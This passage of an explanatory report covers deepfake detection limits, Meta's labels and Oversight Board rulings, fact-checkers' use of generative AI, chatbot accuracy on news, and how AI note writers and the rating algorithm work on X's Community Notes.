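| One detector with the average image detector's measured rates | about 280 | about 116,000 | 0.2% |

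Everyday uploads differ from the pictures in that benchmark, so the last two rows are only rough guides. For video, *Reality Perception Gap* directly reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Seven specialised detectors caught 0.6% to 14.1% of the fakes, so the best would find 141 of the 1,000.

Requiring two flags also loses fakes that only one detector would have caught. Gemini, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of 94 images that all ten image detectors in WildAIGC-Bench missed. A platform could instead act on a flag from either system, but it would then get the false alarms of both. WildAIGC-Bench paired image detectors with general-purpose models in this way, and only 35 of 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

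The most independent second test is usually a different kind of evidence, such as an older copy of the picture or a witness. Finding this evidence takes an investigator time, so it makes sense to reserve the work for items that already look suspicious or are spreading quickly.

### What a detector score leaves open

Even a perfect detector would pass the flood photograph with its false caption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly criticizes detection benchmarks for measuring whether systems can classify synthetic media, when the people who deploy these systems want to prevent deception.

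Fake footage can also depict a real event. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, but the Oversight Board notes that an attack on the prison did take place. Someone who heard only that the video was fake might well conclude that the attack never happened.

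Detection tools can also flag harmless edits. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video as AI-manipulated. The experts who reviewed it found blurred sections and a red circle added to point out a key area. These edits altered the video but weren't deceptive. Wojciak and anlen use the case to argue that people need to interpret the tools' results.

A forger can also fake audio by hiring an impersonator, in which case a detector may correctly find no sign of AI even though the voice is somebody else's. When a leaked call appeared to show Dorote Yurashvili, a Georgian clergyman, withdrawing his support for protests, fact-checkers therefore asked both whether AI had made the recording and whether he was the speaker.

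People also dismiss real footage as fake. Researchers call the benefit liars get from this the liar's dividend. The Oversight Board observed it during the American operation to capture Venezuela's president and during mass protests in Iran, when some people presented fakes as real and others called real material fabricated. A low detector score is weak evidence that footage is real, because many fakes also get low scores. Someone usually has to gather evidence that it is real from the original file, other footage of the event and people who know the place.

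### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Most newsrooms and fact-checking organisations have no forensic analyst. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give them access to media forensics experts. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders submit suspicious files, and the experts examine them with detection tools and their own methods. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the service is needed because local groups lack access to specialists, the tools are unreliable, and their results are hard to interpret.

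The experts can try methods that an automated system would not. One team received a recording that supposedly featured Marcelo Claure, a Bolivian businessman, discussing his influence over the media. They generated an AI version of his voice and compared it with the recording. In another case, a linguist and native Spanish speaker helped confirm that a recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic by studying speech rhythms and grammar. Voice comparison requires genuine samples, so it works less well for people who have rarely spoken in public.

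Experts have limits too. The force's tools gave inconclusive results for a low-resolution video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture. Tools performed poorly on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects, and experts who didn't know the local language could not spot mistakes in the results and had to accept them. When a human rights group sent in extremely graphic footage, some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools, whose results fortunately agreed.

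These accounts come from WITNESS's own staff and concern unusually difficult cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they make a good case for local knowledge. WITNESS is now adding some of that knowledge. Its *Reality Check* announces a first regional force that brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts for the October 2026 election.

### Meta's labels and the Oversight Board

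Platforms have to act on this evidence, and Meta mostly does so with labels. The Oversight Board describes three of them:

- "AI Info" marks AI-generated material. Meta applies it automatically only to still images, using their metadata. For video and audio it mostly depends on users admitting that they used AI.
- "High Risk" marks digitally altered media that is particularly likely to deceive people about a matter of public importance. Only Meta's internal policy teams can apply it.
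- "High Risk AI" is the same label for media made or altered with AI, and has the same restriction.

The Board's decision on the Israel-Iran conflict concerns a video posted on Facebook on June 15, 2025. It supposedly showed live footage of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, and it received more than 700,000 views. White birds flew unrealistically through the picture, and several commenters said the video was AI-generated. Six users reported it, and a Meta classifier put it in the fact-checkers' queue on the same day, but nobody reviewed it.

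AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok. The Board suspects the text overlaid on the Facebook version may have stopped Meta's matching system from treating the two as copies. When Meta's policy team finally examined the video, it decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. Its questions also led Meta to investigate the page, which had posed as a news source, and disable three accounts behind it.

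In the Philippines, a user posted protest footage paired with chants supporting the former president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta's systems flagged the video and reduced its visibility outside the United States, but fact-checkers never reached it because their queue was too long, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed that the post could stay up but said it was nearly identical to content that fact-checkers had already rated.

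In both cases software had flagged the post as suspicious, so a more accurate detector would have helped little unless Meta had let it apply a label or someone had reviewed the posts in the queue.

Members of the Oversight Board disagree about what should happen once a fake is identified. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a realistic video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rape by refugees. She and another person reported it, and both appealed when it stayed up, but no human at Meta reviewed it. A majority of the Board ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees. If it had not been hate speech, the majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred "AI Info". Another minority would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies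 so few AI labels in practice.

The case for labels is based on free expression. The Board holds that preventing people from being misled is not enough reason by itself to restrict speech, and a label leaves the post available. But Meta's manipulated-media labels don't reduce a post's reach, whereas a fact-checker's False rating does. Labels also have to be applied to the right content. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the councillor's video was in an album with an image that appeared to be real and protest footage whose sound seemed to be AI-generated. A single label for the whole album would have been wrong about part of it.

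On the same day, September 17, 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video of a female campaigner. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company originally left the video up because its rule against unwanted manipulated imagery does not cover invented conduct. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that the Board also recommended wider use of high-risk labels, reduced distribution for posts with those labels, and warning screens that users must click through. Meta must obey the rulings on the two videos, but it has 60 days to respond to the recommendations and can reject them.

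## Checking a new claim, from selection to verdict

When nobody has checked a claim before, a fact-checker has to research it from scratch. Suppose a caller tells a local radio phone-in on the morning after the flood: "The council has halved its flood budget since 2020. Last night it switched the pumps off to save money. We'll be under water again by Christmas." The fact-checker can settle the budget claim from the council's published accounts, but the pump claim depends on records and witnesses that nobody has consulted yet. The remark about Christmas is only a prediction.

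### Finding checkable statements

Software finds most of the claims. A speech recognition program transcribes the broadcast, and a classifier like Full Fact's picks out the claims about the budget and the pumps and drops the prediction. Transcription matters because politicians make many of their claims aloud. The News Machines newsletter article *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes the charity's tools monitoring a Liberian presidential debate while it streamed on Facebook. A person should still listen to the recording before publishing anything, since one wrongly transcribed year would change the budget claim.

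Readers' doubts are another source of leads. Many people on X ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* introduces a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most of these requests. Indicator considers many requests a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok replied. The dashboard covers only requests in English on X, so it would miss the radio caller.

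### Choosing which claims matter

Software can count a post's views and estimate how far it will spread, but popularity alone is not enough to decide what to check. Suppose two million people have seen a false rumour that a singer has cancelled a tour, and 3,000 have seen a false post saying that the bridge out of a flooded town is safe. A fact-checker should start with the post about the bridge, because people may drive onto the bridge tonight.

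The harm a claim can do depends on its reach, but also on how many people believe it, what they do as a result, how badly that could turn out and whether a fact-check would arrive in time to help. A model might help predict some of this, but weighing a small risk of drowning against a large number of disappointed fans is a value judgement that data about past posts can't settle.

*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* introduces a collection in which one contributor wants fact-checkers to give priority to claims that can cause substantive harm, meaning objectively verifiable injuries to the interests of a person, a group or wider society. This standard puts the bridge claim first but is less helpful with the budget claim. A wrong figure for flood spending may injure nobody, but voters have good reason to want the right one before an election, so public interest has to count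 as well. Fact-checkers who promise to be non-partisan also need to notice if they keep checking one party and ignoring another.

A classifier can still save time by sorting the day's claims. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) notes that developers have largely built these classifiers around professional fact-checkers' priorities. The classifiers will probably reproduce the fact-checkers' blind spots. If fact-checkers have rarely looked at claims about small towns, a classifier trained on their choices may well rank the pump claim near the bottom.

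Published fact-checks also aren't a fair sample of what people say. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that fact-checkers pick claims they consider worth checking and don't publish every result. The share of fact-checks that end in "False" is therefore a poor guide to the share of claims that are false.

True claims are the most obvious omission from fact-checkers' work. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite research that found True or Mostly True verdicts in only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another American fact-checker. To see what ordinary users doubt, they took a random 10% sample (47,899) of the requests that X users made to Grok in January and February 2026 with phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample, and judged 51.4% of these true.

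Grok makes mistakes, so this percentage is approximate. But when Perplexity, another AI system, judged a sample of the same posts, it agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts of true or false. People evidently doubt a lot of accurate material. Confirming a true report that the bridge has collapsed might do as much good as debunking a false one.

### Looking for evidence

To check the budget claim, a fact-checker only has to find the accounts online and compare two years. The pump claim needs new evidence. The fact-checker might call the engineer who was on duty, request the pump log, or read drainage committee minutes that exist only on paper.

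Researchers mostly test AI systems on claims that web pages can settle. AVeriTeC, a widely used benchmark, contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. As *ClaimCheck* (2025) explains, each claim comes with a verdict and questions and answers based on web evidence. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The benchmark also includes about 1,000 stored web articles per claim, so researchers can test systems without a live search.

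*ClaimCheck* gives scores for several older systems. GPT-4o chose the right verdict for 53.2% of claims when it had no evidence to read. InFact, which uses the same model but consults the stored articles, got 72.4%.

Newer systems can do more of what a human researcher does. The agents in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) search the live web, run reverse image searches and use geolocation tools. Their developers restrict searches by date, presumably so that an agent can't find the published fact-check and copy its verdict.

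A date limit makes the test fairer, but the test still doesn't measure original reporting. On AVeriTeC, the correct verdict on the pump claim would be "not enough evidence", so a system would get full marks for stopping at the point where a fact-checker would start making phone calls.

More recent models have done well on breaking news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. The test ran for two weeks in February 2026 and covered BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

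| System | Test | Evidence available | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AVeriTeC | None | 53.2% |
| InFact (uses GPT-4o) | AVeriTeC | Stored articles | 72.4% |
| HerO (uses Llama 3.1 70B) | AVeriTeC | Stored articles | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | BBC news questions | Live search | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | BBC news questions | Live search | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | BBC news questions | Live search | 90.4% |
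| Gemini 3 Pro | BBC news questions | Live search | 93.7% |
| Grok 4 | BBC news questions | Live search | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BBC news questions | Live search | 95.6% |

An AVeriTeC system has to judge a disputed claim, whereas the chatbots only had to pick out a reported detail from five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from a later day's questions, the best systems' scores fell by 11–13% and the average drop was 16–17%. The companies have since released new models, which may do better.

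Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant, and models that found a correct source almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is unusually easy to find online. A weekly paper that covers one flooded town would probably be harder to find, and it may be the only outlet that reported on the pumps.

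The models were also easy to mislead. Systems that had scored 88–96% on sound questions got 19–70% right when the researchers added a subtle false premise to the question. The most vulnerable one accepted invented facts 64% of the time. This matters for fact-checking because people rarely phrase their doubts neutrally. Someone who asks "Why did the council switch the pumps off?", for example, is assuming that it did.

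### Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

Suppose the fact-checker obtains the pump log, which shows that one of four pumps stopped for 40 minutes. The engineer says it overheated. A former employee provides an email that told staff to save electricity. The caller was right that a pump went off, but the claim was that the council switched the pumps off to save money. The fact-checker needs to find out whether the email is genuine, whether it applied to pumps and whether anyone acted on it that night.

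A language model can set out the accounts side by side, point out contradictions, and suggest what is missing, such as the pump's temperature readings. Fact-checkers generally decide the verdict themselves, as Full Fact did in early 2025.

Models have had trouble reproducing professional verdicts, though carefully selected evidence has helped, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

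This test is harsh in that the line between neighbouring ratings is partly PolitiFact's own convention, so a model can understand the evidence and still choose the wrong label. The pump claim would cause the same difficulty, since one editor might call it False and another say it was missing context.

### Writing the explanation

Drafting is easier to automate because the facts are already available. CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, added a drafting task in 2026. As *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains, the organisers supply a claim, its verdict and a set of source documents, and each system writes the fact-checking article. The scoring covers how closely the draft agrees with the professionals' article, how accurate and complete its citations are, and how much of the supplied evidence it includes.

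The organisers supply the verdict, so the software never has to reach one. If the verdict were wrong, the software could still write a fluent, well-cited article supporting it. A fact-checker who uses such a draft therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the links, and an editor normally approves the result.

### How fact-checkers use generative AI

The fullest recent account of this division of work is *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), for which Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers from 28 organisations that operate in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twenty-four participants had mainly editorial jobs, and five had mainly technical ones.

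The people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. Some only typed questions into a chatbot, while some organisations had built their own systems or offered the public a chatbot that answered questions about claims. An earlier set of interviews, *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), described possible uses in editing, investigation and media literacy. By 2025, AI was part of ordinary work for Bozkurt's participants.

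They nevertheless treated it as an assistant within a process that people led. One told the researchers that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". They had several reasons:

- Models invented facts, sources and citations, and sounded confident when they were wrong.
- Model outputs are probabilistic, which added uncertainty to work that needs firm answers.
- It was often hard to trace a statement back to its source, though a fact-check is supposed to let readers follow the evidence.
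- Performance was uneven across languages. One participant, whose organisation works in several parts of Africa, complained that platforms' AI tools come from one part of the world and misread questions from elsewhere.

Cost, restricted access and a lack of staff also limited what organisations could do. A small team may leave a task to a person because it can't afford the software, whether or not it thinks the task should be automated.

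The sample is biased because participants had to work for a signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network and already use generative AI, according to the study's *Participant demographics, data collection, and limitations appendix*. The study therefore leaves out fact-checkers who refuse to use AI and can't show how many do use it. All the interviews were in English. The study is also a year old, so some complaints about invented sources may apply less to current models. The objection that readers must be able to trace the evidence depends less on the error rate.

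### When chatbots answer the public directly

Some people now turn to chatbots instead of fact-checkers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of the answers people get from AI assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of roughly 3,000 answers. The share rose to 81% when smaller problems were included,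 according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*.

The 45% figure counts answers with any serious problem, not just false ones. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The EBU reported that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. A missing or wrong source is still serious for verification, because the user can't easily check the answer.

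The assistants had been improving. In the BBC's own results, the EBU found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* that a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, produced results similar to the international ones. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures are a fair description of the assistants in 2025, but a weak basis for judging the models people use now.

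On X, people can publicly request a fact-check by tagging Grok under a post, and they usually get an answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. A later version of the paper gives a total of about 1.56 million.

The two versions also differ on how well Grok does. In the earlier one, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers used without going through X did about as well as the humans. Wack and Warren report the newer result, for which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one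 another 59.3% of the time.

The 58% figure measures how often Grok agreed with the fact-checkers, not how often it was right. If professionals agree with each other on only 59% of posts, no system could match all of them much more often. The result reflects well on Grok, and it also shows that verdicts involve judgement. But the fact-checkers were hired to rate posts for a study, and their ratings may be less reliable than the verdict of a full investigation that colleagues have reviewed.

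Grok's answers often lacked specific sources. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. Without a named source or link, a user has little to check even a correct verdict against. However, Grok reaches many posts that other systems don't. It gave about 30 answers for every post in the sample that displayed a Community Note.

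Direct answers from chatbots look riskiest during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. During the same conflict, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six repeated this false claim as fact, six days after it first appeared. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also endorsed it, and the Perplexity account said that multiple credible reports confirmed it. A system that counts pages can easily mistake ten websites repeating one unsupported claim for ten separate pieces of evidence.

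The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Full Fact tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, through their programming interfaces and found chatbots repeating misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and royal quarrels. The Gemini website later debunked the claims consistently. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material during that year's Middle East conflict, but in other cases answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language site Factnameh.

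In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his co-authors found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### What better models would change

There is a strong argument that retrieval will need very few people if models keep improving. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems on comparable earlier tests scored about 70–80%, while four of the systems they tested scored above 90% on news that was only hours old. Most of the remaining errors came from not finding the right page, which better search can fix. Drafting should improve too. A current model could probably find the council's accounts, compare the two budgets and write most of the article, leaving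 the fact-checker to confirm the figures and approve the text.

The argument is weaker for the pump claim, because no search can retrieve a log that the council hasn't released. Software may well be able to request the log or even ring the engineer, but a faster model won't make the council reply sooner. An engineer who could lose his job for talking will also want his name protected, and he has good reason to want that promise from a person who can be held to it. If the council refuses to release the log, somebody has to decide whether the story is worth a long dispute.

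Chatbots also depend on the fact-checkers they might replace, as when Grok cites Factnameh. If falling income forces more fact-checkers to close, search tools will find fewer reliable accounts, and the loss will be greatest in languages and places that few outlets cover.

The boundary between the two kinds of claim can move. If the council published its pump data online as it came in, a model could check within seconds whether a pump had stopped. The data would show only when it stopped, so a fact-checker would still have to ask the people on duty why. How much fact-checking people have to do therefore depends partly on what public bodies choose to release.

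## Community Notes on X: AI systems write and people rate

Fact-checkers normally send their drafts to an editor before publication, but Community Notes on X relies instead on agreement between volunteers who usually disagree. X started the system in January 2021 and has also let AI programs write notes since September 2025, though people still do all the rating. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that ordinary users could see in the first three weeks of May 2026.

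### How ratings decide what users see

Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, the larger political camp could get any note it liked displayed. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the scoring algorithm, which models the rating *r* that a user *u* gives a note *n*:

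*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the global average, or how favourably people rate notes in general.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term. It is high for people who rate most notes helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, the appeal the note has for raters whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

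The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers the raters' viewpoint factors from their rating histories, so nobody labels the raters. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the factor closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left. The note term is the helpfulness score, which must be high for a note to get helpful status and appear under the post.

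Suppose two contributors write notes on the old flood photograph. Note A calls it a smear by the council's right-wing opponents. Note B gives the true year and country and links to the original. A hundred people rate each note. In this invented example, the global average is 0.3 and a note needs a note term of 0.4. All raters are equally generous, so their rater terms are 0. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1.

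| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 80 of 80 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown to users? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model has to produce a rating of 1 for left-leaning raters and 0 for right-leaning ones. A note term of 0.2 and a note factor of −0.5 give these results: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the left, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. The viewpoint factors account for most of the high ratings from the left, so the note term stays small. Another thousand left-leaning raters who rated the note 1 wouldn't change these values. Note B has no partisan gap, so the note term alone raises its rating from 0.3 to 0.8 (0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8).

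The real algorithm also pulls every note term towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most. If the pull had the same effect as two extra ratings that put the term at zero, Note B's score would be 0.36 after five ratings, 0.42 after ten and 0.49 after a hundred. The note would miss the threshold at first, even though raters liked it just as much then as later.

Notes that raters clearly reject get the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful". The rest stay in "Needs More Ratings", including notes that few people have looked at and notes with plenty of support from only one side, which a separate filter holds back. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an American think tank's analysis of public data from September 2025 to March 2026, found 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes in this undecided group.

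### From a user's doubt to a published note

AI programs take part through the AI Note Writer API, which lets them fetch posts, submit notes and follow the ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the API most fully in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's owner, so they are evaluating their employer's product, though they have published its code.

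A new AI writer must first pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them need working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion also checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish a note.

After that, X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If raters reject eight of the writer's last ten notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to two a day.

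The biggest AI writer by far is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, which uses the public interface and has to follow the same rules. It works like this:

1. X collects posts that users doubt, because they have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true. It sorts them into four feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000, each with at least one sign of doubt. A typical post is ten hours old when it shows up in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest.
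2. A selection model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, using their text, their author's record and how people have reacted to them.
3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft notes. Either can decline if the post seems fine or the evidence is too thin. SpaceXAI trained one of them on what raters had previously found helpful.
4. Rejection filters examine the drafts. One predicts whether raters will like the note. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third looks at screenshots of the post and the sources, and if the note claims that a picture is old, a source has to contain exactly the same picture.
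5. The writer submits the surviving notes. Contributors see a label that identifies them as AI-generated and rate them in the same system as human notes.
6. A deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are unlikely to succeed. It usually waits for five ratings but can act after three or four if it is very confident.

Very few posts make it through all this. These are the numbers for the largest feed between June 2 and June 29, 2026:

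| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the selection model | 116,649 |
| Given a draft | 76,787 |
| Given a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Given a helpful note | 946 |

Models therefore filtered out almost 99% of the posts in this feed before anyone could rate a note from the Community Writer, although some of them got another chance in a smaller feed.

Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as other writers did. Part of this efficiency comes from deleting weak notes before many people have rated them.

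AI and human writers also covered different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues think that on the 42%, contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and saw no need to write their own. That probably happens, but on many of these posts, nobody may have wanted to write a note in the first place. Either way, X was displaying 86% more new notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers were introduced.

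### Raters' time is scarce

An AI writer can produce as many notes as its owner will pay for, but a note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach "helpful" status. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten. Li and colleagues, several of whom worked at X, warned of this problem before X admitted the first AI writer. The quotas, selection model, rejection filters and deletion model all ration raters' attention.

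Rationing seems to work, as R Street Institute calculated that AI notes used 304 ratings for each one that reached helpful status, compared with 908 for human notes. It also estimated that 7,040 AI notes had gone without a verdict only because too few people rated them, and that about 6,200 of these would have reached helpful status with enough ratings. The 6,200 estimate is probably too high because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that got a verdict. Contributors can skip notes that don't impress them, and few people care much about a note on an obscure post.

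The supply of volunteers isn't growing to match. An Indicator article on the community's contraction in 2025 reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month had fallen by 8.4%. Contributors earn the right to write notes by rating them, so writers and raters are mostly the same sort of people, and the number of raters may be falling too.

Writing notes faster has limited benefit if they then wait for ratings. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful note, by which time most people who will ever see the post have seen it. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* also complain that notes are published slowly. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first on 60% of posts. But R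 Street Institute found that AI and human notes waited about equally long for a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

### A test on the same posts

AI writers choose their posts, so a high success rate might only mean that they choose easy ones. Li and Bakker largely avoided this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Their own AI writer ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast did the research, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and together the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

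A higher share of human notes than AI notes reached helpful status (18.02% against 13.07%), but these raw rates don't account for timing. X gave the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write as soon as they saw something wrong. Where a post had notes of both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one, which gave them longer to collect ratings. The median human note got 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Since the scoring algorithm marks down notes with few ratings, the AI notes would have done worse even if raters liked them equally.

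Li and Bakker adjusted for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings, allowing for each rater's generosity and politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones.

They then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran the scoring algorithm again. The AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Among the AI notes, 2.40% reached helpful status, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both shares are tiny because the method discards most of the ratings. This is decent evidence that raters like this AI writer's notes at least as much as human ones, but much weaker evidence that more of the AI notes would be displayed if the timing were equal.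 Raters may also have learned something from one note before judging another, and the data don't include the order in which they read the notes.

The reasons raters selected are more informative than the scores. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). Their main complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Among ratings that were at least partly negative, 36.6% of those for AI notes included this complaint, compared with 25.7% of those for human notes. Often the AI writer had corrected a joke or an opinion. R Street Institute found the same weakness across AI writers. One correctly identified where a meme character came from, although the post was a pop-culture joke that didn't claim otherwise.

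The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest giving it reverse image search and watermark checks, which it lacked. Those tools could help more than good writing with the old flood photograph.

### Drafts that people help to revise

Contributors who comment on drafts might supply the judgement that AI writers lack. X introduced a feature for this, Collaborative Notes, in February 2026. An experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions produced by May 5, which covered 10,600 posts.

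About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted criticism of its sources most often, accepting 37.7% of those suggestions at least in part. It adopted only 1.2% of moral or personal judgements. Nearly 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, and Grok adopted few of these.

Feedback improved the drafts. On average, the final version of a note had a higher helpfulness score than the first, and notes with more revisions gained more. The highest-scoring version showed an even bigger improvement, but this comparison is less useful because picking the highest of several noisy scores produces a gain even if the versions are equally good. Suggestions that disputed the main claim were among those associated with the largest gains, while suggestions from people with extreme political factors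 were associated with smaller ones.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of ordinary human notes over the same period. The main reason appears to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Each new version has to collect new ratings, and only 41% of people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so a revision can set a note back even when it improves the text. De and colleagues propose carrying earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how much opinions have shifted.

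The posts may also be harder. About three-quarters of those with a collaborative note had no ordinary note of either kind, so even a 1.8% success rate adds some coverage.

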